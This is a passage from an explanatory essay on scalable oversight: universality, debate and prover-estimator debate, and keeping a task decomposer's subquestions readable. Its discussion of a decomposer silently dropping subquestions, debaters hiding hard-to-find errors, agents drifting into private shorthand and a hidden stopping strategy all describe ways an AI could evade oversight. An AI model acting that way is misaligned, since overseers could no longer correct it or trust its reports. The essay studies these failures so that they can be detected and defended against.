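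Universality would be most useful against a decomposer that conceals information. Gradual selection is harder to deal with. If a small penalty removes the subquestion about riders over hundreds of training batches, the final decomposer may have no beliefs about riders for the overseer to uncover. Christiano's answer to a similar problem is to treat the entire process, including the selection, as the computation C. The training run in effect contains the information that asking about riders lowers the score, and a universal overseer would know this too, but planners would still have to decide whether the missing subquestion matters.

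Nobody has shown how to build such an overseer. Christiano believed that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal, but he called his definition of universality preliminary and left "reasonable" informal. He did not think any of the practical versions he listed would plausibly qualify without further mechanisms. Splitting judgement into small pieces makes universality harder to achieve, because people can use some of their knowledge only when they see the whole task.

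### When nobody can find the flaw

Even a universal overseer is guaranteed to know only what the decomposer knows. This guarantee doesn't help if the decomposer has made a mistake and doesn't know where it is.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe running into this problem while testing debate, in which two debaters defend different answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Their debaters were people arguing about physics problems. The researchers changed the rules to prevent evasion, ambiguity and several other tricks, but they couldn't fix one other. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the bad one.

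Constructing such an argument doesn't require knowing where the error is. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement S that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- S is true.
- If S is true, then F is true.

If S is false, the first claim is wrong. If S is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Neither the debater nor the opponent knows which claim is wrong. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with a new statement. Two rounds produce four claims, exactly one of which is false, and ten rounds produce 1,024.

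Checking a sample of the steps is little help when a single error can make a long argument wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks 50 steps at random finds the error 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the judge sees 50 sound steps, just as in an honest argument. If an argument could be wrong only when at least 50 of its steps were, the same check would find an error in a wrong argument about 93% of the time or more.

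Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. Honest arguments in their physics debates could be long and fragile. In two examples of honest arguments, the tree of claims already had around 30 parts when less than half finished. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

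A reply below their post describes the equivalent for iterated amplification as a decomposition containing questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. A decomposer might split "Will the second design stay within its budget?" into 1,000 cost estimates. X gives a plausible figure for each and the team adds them up, but one figure is badly wrong. It may be impossible to tell this tree from a good one without expanding all of it.

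The deception could arise without anyone intending it. Training that rewards confident verdicts could favour splits whose mistakes are hard to find, because the overseer rarely penalises them. Planners could read all 1,000 estimates, find each one reasonable, and still miss the mistakes.

Asking for the decomposer's real reasons may not work either. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write an argument a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from concepts and instincts built up over years, and an argument that avoids those concepts can be far longer than the reasoning behind their answer. A trained decomposer could have the same difficulty, even if it tried to be honest.

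### Betting on the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving the opponent an easier job. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
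2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining piece directly.

In each round, the prover wins points if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the new probabilities.

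In a simplified version with a single round, a false claim rests on ten subclaims. One subclaim is false, but neither AI has any information about which one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says that one of these figures is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. A prover with ten true subclaims would gain 0.1 every time. A prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding an error so well that even it can't find the error.

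The general result depends on how sensitive an argument is to mistakes. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies support a drug because 8 of 12 do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes at most 20% of the time, however the errors are correlated. For an argument with 12 steps that must all be right, ρ is 12, so the same error rate changes the conclusion at most 60% of the time.

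With d levels of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Against a good estimator, no prover can average more than

(share of its answers that are right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an amount that the estimator can make smaller by using more computation. A prover that is right 60% of the time therefore gets little more than 60% of what an honest one could earn. But fragile arguments make the reward very small. With three levels, it is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/20,736 when ρ is 12, so the second prover would get a much weaker training signal.

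The protocol rejects unstable honest arguments along with dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. In July 2026 they corrected an error in their main theorem caused by their original definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the corrected condition further.

Besides stability, the scheme assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly, that people judge the smallest pieces correctly, and that the estimator has access to whatever the prover knows. Irving stated the last assumption in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary he wrote with Brown-Cohen. He said that a much stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against, so the scheme needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows", where A is the prover and B is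 the estimator. This is close to the condition that universality is meant to capture.

The number of subclaims in each split, q, also has to stay small, because the theorem's limit on the estimator's size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q). Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies the limit by 65,536. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists, but the procedure in their proof needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such an estimator.

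The first attempt to train models with the protocol did not succeed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate from a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. They may be right, but the small models and shallow debates are also a likely cause. The experiment also didn't test hidden errors. It shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee successful training, but it is weak evidence of how today's strongest models would do.

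Barnes admired the theoretical work but didn't think it solved her original examples. She said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether hidden errors are a problem for schemes that split up tasks. She also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Planners could use this approach to forecast how many people will use a tram line, by comparing surveys, similar cities and past trends. It would be less useful for checking a budget that is wrong if any large item is wrong.

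### What would catch a decomposer that has drifted?

Prover-estimator debate doesn't require the prover to split questions as a person would. If the prover finds a strange way to forecast ridership, the estimator can bet against its subclaims, and people only have to judge the small pieces at the end. The protocol handles drift in method well where its assumptions hold.

It is much weaker against drift in what the decomposer is trying to find out. The theorem assumes a procedure that defines the correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this procedure to a plan or set of instructions in ordinary language, with human judgement used along the way. If the instructions define the better transit design as the one that carries more people for less money, a prover that never mentions wheelchair users can be completely correct, and the estimator has no false claim to bet against. If the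 instructions also require a check on who would be badly served, the prover can't win by skipping that check.

A universal overseer could tell planners that training had removed the subquestion about riders, while the debate might never reveal the removal. Each method would cover part of what the other misses, but both depend on people recognising that the missing subquestion matters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists good human input and a solution to the problem of hidden errors as separate requirements.

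If one of these methods worked, people would not have to read every subquestion, but they would still need to understand the instructions well enough to foresee what following them would lead to. The mayor's case shows how hard that can be. If the instructions told the system to find out what she values and then do whatever is best by those values, a perfectly run debate would reward the prover for following them.

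## Can training keep a learned decomposition readable?

Developers can keep a model's text close to ordinary language during training, but this usually lowers performance, and most of the evidence comes from single models solving math problems. Planners who oversee a decomposer need subquestions that are readable and faithful, meaning that the verdict depends on them.

### Does splitting a question make reasoning more faithful?

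Early evidence on faithfulness came from prompting a model without extra training. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for a language model to answer multiple-choice questions. In the first, chain of thought, the model wrote out its reasoning step by step. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in one continuous text. In the third, it answered each subquestion separately, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model would ask when each band formed.

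The researchers used 1,200 questions and tested faithfulness in two ways. They inserted a mistake into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on that reasoning. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer. The suggestion never appeared in the model's reasoning, so any loss of accuracy came from an influence that the reasoning left out.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
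|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The last row suggests that separation matters more than the question-and-answer format. An agent asked when a band formed can't be swayed by a suggestion it never sees. But separate subquestions added only 2.1 points to the 79.7% the model scored with example questions and no written reasoning, while chain of thought added 6.3.

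Separation also leaves the decomposer exposed to the user's expectations. If a mayor mentions that she expects the second transit design to win, the agent estimating maintenance costs won't know, but the decomposer will. It could then ask mostly about the second design's strengths, and the transcript would accurately record every answer but not why the decomposer chose those questions.

### What happens to the text when only the answer counts?

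Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't know how further training would change this trade-off. Training a model only for correct answers brings another problem, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is readable.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model this way on grade-school math. Its solutions became longer, worked through each problem several times, and late in training were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

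Some reports of unreadable reasoning have turned out to be unreliable. Arun Jose reported in 2025 that the open model DeepSeek-R1 sometimes reasoned in gibberish. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different company hosting the model. An AI judge gave 20% of the original samples a score of 7 or more for illegibility, but none of the new ones. The new run also got more questions right (41% compared with 37%), so the original host had probably set up the model badly. Jose found this convincing and said his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models, and warns about relying on AI judges to detect it.

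OpenAI's models provide clearer evidence. A comment on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is more efficient than English, and thinks o3 drifted because nothing gave it a reason to write like a person. By contrast, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a departure from English that was clearly useful. While playing puzzle games, Astra kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were and which actions had to come next. A patient reader could probably learn to follow these notes, but would have to start again if another model invented a different shorthand.

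Training could realistically make a learned decomposition hard to read. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on grade-school math. Some copies learned from worked solutions, and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right answer. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed other models part of it, without the problem, and asked them to guess the answer it would reach.

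Two of the models, Llama and Gemma, initially solved less than a tenth of the problems. Reinforcement learning made their reasoning harder to follow than learning from worked solutions did. Copies that differed only in their random seed also had more trouble following each other's reasoning, so the copies had come to reason in different ways. The third model, Qwen, already solved about 61% of the problems, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Its reasoning stayed about as readable with either method.

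Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour instead of improving at what it can already do. They studied only three small models, which is a weak basis for a general rule. But if the conclusion holds, it is a problem for iterated amplification, which is meant for tasks that nobody can do yet.

Better reasoning can still be easy to read. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the beginnings of about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and tested whether the weaker models could finish the problems. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be somewhat less useful to the weaker ones (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The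 models differ in many ways besides training, so the study can't isolate training's effect.

Reasoning can also be readable but incomplete. According to *TRACE* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned hints in only a minority of the cases where they had used them.

These findings apply only partly to a decomposer. A chain of thought mainly has to be useful to the model that writes it, whereas a subquestion has to make sense to whoever answers it. The answers also go directly into the verdict, which makes them harder to ignore. However, X answers each subquestion in a single step and shows no reasoning, so even a perfectly readable transcript explains only one level of the work.

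### Messages between agents that train together

Writing subquestions for a second reader keeps them clear only if that reader expects ordinary language. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which Lee, Cho and Kiela trained agents to communicate in human language, then rewarded them for succeeding at a task. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages moved away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning.

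The agents that Gandhi and colleagues trained could in principle drift in the same way. The same network writes the subtasks and carries them out, so it can learn both sides of a private code. Helpers can also reply with any kind of data, not just sentences. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is less exposed to this risk because its subagents stay frozen. If the orchestrator invented an abbreviation, the subagents might misunderstand it and do worse, so training would discourage it.

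In iterated amplification, X keeps training, so it can adapt to a decomposer's shorthand. Suppose a reward-trained decomposer shortens "Which riders would each design serve badly?" to "riders neg?". X may answer incorrectly at first, but once it has trained on such questions, the abbreviation will work and there will be no pressure to change it back. Developers could test for this by occasionally sending subquestions to an old, frozen copy of X. A sudden drop in the quality of its answers would suggest that the decomposer and the current X had come to rely on a private shorthand, though it might also mean that the questions had become harder.

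Some researchers would prefer agents to communicate without text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems in which agents pass each other their internal numerical states, and *Learning to Communicate* (2026) argues that text loses information and makes it harder to train agents together. But *Beyond tokens* notes that text messages also serve as an audit log. If a decomposer passed on internal states instead, planners would have no subquestions to read.

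### New human demonstrations in every round

The most direct way to keep a decomposer close to human practice is to continue training it on how people decompose tasks. This preserves both their wording and their choice of subquestions. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on a fixed source of examples can move a model only a finite distance from human language, while rewarding correct answers sets no limit. That distance could still be large, and it depends on the examples, so if planners write in jargon, the decomposer will too.

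Training on demonstrations can work better than reinforcement learning. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, Llama solved 32% of the problems after learning from worked solutions and 23% after reinforcement learning. Gemma solved 24% and 12%. Qwen, which was much stronger to begin with, did better with reinforcement learning (79% compared with 63%). Demonstrations may therefore be most useful early on, when a decomposer is still poor at splitting questions.

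Researchers tried this method on decomposition itself in the 2018 experiments, but with a program instead of human demonstrators. If people gave the demonstrations, the main drawbacks would be the time it took them and the limits of their methods.

### A penalty for departing from human choices

A decomposer could instead train on scores while paying a price for departing from human practice. The usual price is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Let h(d | s) be the probability that a frozen model trained to imitate people makes choice d in situation s, and let π(d | s) be the same probability for the decomposer in training. Then

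KL(π ‖ h) = Σ π(d | s) log [π(d | s) / h(d | s)]

where the sum is over all possible choices. The divergence is zero if the two models have identical probabilities, and grows as the decomposer favours choices that the imitator seldom makes. Training tries to maximise

average score − β × KL(π ‖ h)

where β sets how expensive it is to depart from the imitator. The best possible decomposer under this rule gives each choice a probability proportional to h × e^(r/β), where r is the average score that follows from the choice.

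Suppose the imitator asks about badly served riders 95% of the time, but leaving the question out raises the average score by 0.02. It asks about flooded tunnels only once in a thousand times, although doing so raises the score by 0.05. The rule then gives these results:

| β | How often the decomposer asks about badly served riders | How often it asks about flooded tunnels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.2% |
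| 0.01 | 72% | 13% |
| 0.001 | Almost never | Almost always |

A strong penalty protects the question about riders but keeps the question about flooding rare, and a weak one does the opposite. No value of β gives planners both questions reliably, because the penalty depends on how unusual a choice is, not on whether people would approve of it. Planners could solve the problem in this case by adding demonstrations that ask about flooding, but somebody would first have to think of that question.

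The order of the two models in the formula also matters. If the decomposer never asks about riders, KL(π ‖ h) is only log(1/0.05), or about 3, but KL(h ‖ π) is infinite because people often do ask about them. Developers who mainly want to stop questions from disappearing might therefore prefer KL(h ‖ π). Training on human demonstrations already pushes in this direction.

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how a KL penalty, which penalises a model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, affects performance on competition math. They measured readability by how well the earlier version could predict the model's text. The scores below count a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds, and lower surprise means more predictable text.

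| Training | Problems solved | Average surprise per token |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.001) | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| Strong penalty (β = 0.1) | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| No penalty, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 0.114 |

The weak penalty did not improve readability. The strong penalty did, but stopping training early improved it just as much and seemed to lower the score less, though each score is uncertain by about two points. The experiment used one model solving math problems, and the penalty kept it close to an earlier model rather than to people, so the drop in score could be quite different for a decomposer.

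Sullivan and Koller argue that some loss of reward is unavoidable, because they prove that any limit on divergence from human language also limits the best possible reward. But their measure of divergence covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model that wrote ordinary English and never gave a wrong answer would count as infinitely far from people, who do make mistakes. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a good decomposer has to write unreadable subquestions. Sullivan and Koller haven't tested the result in experiments.

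### Rewards for work that a weaker reader can check

Kirchner and colleagues responded to the unreadable solutions by training the model to convince a much smaller one, called the verifier. The verifier scores a batch of solutions, and the larger model's reward depends on how each score compares with the average:

- A correct solution with an above-average score earns the difference.
- A wrong solution with an above-average score loses the difference.
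- Any other solution gets −1, even if it is correct.

The last rule makes being convincing more important than being right. A reward that put correctness first worked less well. To make the verifier harder to fool, the researchers had the larger model produce convincing wrong solutions in some of its training, and the verifier learned to reject them.

After several rounds, people could check the model's helpful solutions as well as they could before training, and the model solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method worked when training the verifier had taken between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computation as training the larger model. It became unstable at 1/10,000, and solutions were hard to read when the two models were the same size, although better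 tuning might have helped in both cases.

Jiao and colleagues later found a way to involve a weaker reader that takes fewer resources. Two copies of a model write each solution together, and a coin flip before each new word decides which copy continues. The junior copy stays frozen, while the senior copy learns from whether the final answer is right. If the senior writes something the junior can't continue, the pair is more likely to get the answer wrong. The trained senior solved 54.9% of problems alone, compared with 55.6% for an ordinarily trained model. When the senior and junior took turns writing lines, they solved 54.7%, compared with 52.4% when an ordinarily trained model took turns with the same junior. The senior's text was also easier for the junior to predict, though that doesn't prove that the junior, or a person, understood it.

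A decomposer could train similarly by taking turns with a frozen model that imitates planners. It would then have an incentive to ask subquestions that a planner could build on. But both methods need a right answer to reward, and the transit question doesn't have one. Like prover-estimator debate, they also wouldn't stop a decomposer from leaving out the question about badly served riders.

### A limited set of permitted splits

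Developers could also allow only certain kinds of decomposition. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that an agent should hand over a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. The agent has to keep splitting any subtask that is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify. They haven't tested this rule. It suits cost estimates, but no amount of splitting will make some questions precise, such as how much it matters that a design serves wheelchair users badly. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a person will usually have to specify the values for highly subjective tasks.

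Restrictions can also apply to words. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), agents may use a term only after they have shown, by applying it to the same events, that they understand it in the same way. This reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. But two agents can agree on a meaning that no person would recognise, so planners would have to take part in the tests too.

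A list of permitted splits would keep the work familiar, but a decomposer could follow the list and still generate only questions about cost. Planners would also have to list the questions it must always include. They could let it generate other questions for their approval, which would allow the one about flooding.

| Method | What it preserves | What it costs | Where researchers have tried it |
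|---|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations each round | Human wording and choices | People's time, and improvements that people haven't thought of | Decomposition in the 2018 experiments, with a program in place of people |
| KL penalty | Choices the imitator often makes | About 5 points with a strong penalty, and little benefit with a weak one | Math by a single model (Jiao and colleagues) |
| Weaker reader | Work that others can check or continue | Some accuracy with a verifier, little or none with a junior partner | Math solutions (Kirchner and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues) |
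| Permitted splits | Familiar kinds of subquestion | Any useful split that isn't on the list | Tomašev and colleagues only propose it, but fixed decompositions are an extreme version |

### Readable questions, hidden strategy

Readable subquestions can still add up to a bad strategy, as in the mayor's case. Suppose two transit designs are equally good, and each subquestion is equally likely to favour either one. If the decomposer always asks five subquestions and picks the design that wins more of them, each design has a 50% chance of being picked. If it has instead learned to stop as soon as the second design is ahead, and otherwise to continue to five, the second design is picked 69% of the time. The second design is ahead after one subquestion in 50% of cases, first gets ahead after three in another 12.5%, and after five in another 6.25%.

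No single transcript would look wrong. Every subquestion would be in plain English, every answer could be correct, and planners sometimes stop early anyway. A verifier that checked the answers would find no mistakes, and a KL penalty might not prevent the change because each decision to stop is only slightly unusual.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues mention a stricter standard from earlier research: whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. Planners could read several transcripts, then see the start of a new one and predict whether the decomposer will ask another question. They could also predict what it would do if the first answer had favoured the other design. If they were repeatedly surprised that it kept asking questions when the first design was ahead, they would have found the strategy, even though each subquestion had seemed clear.
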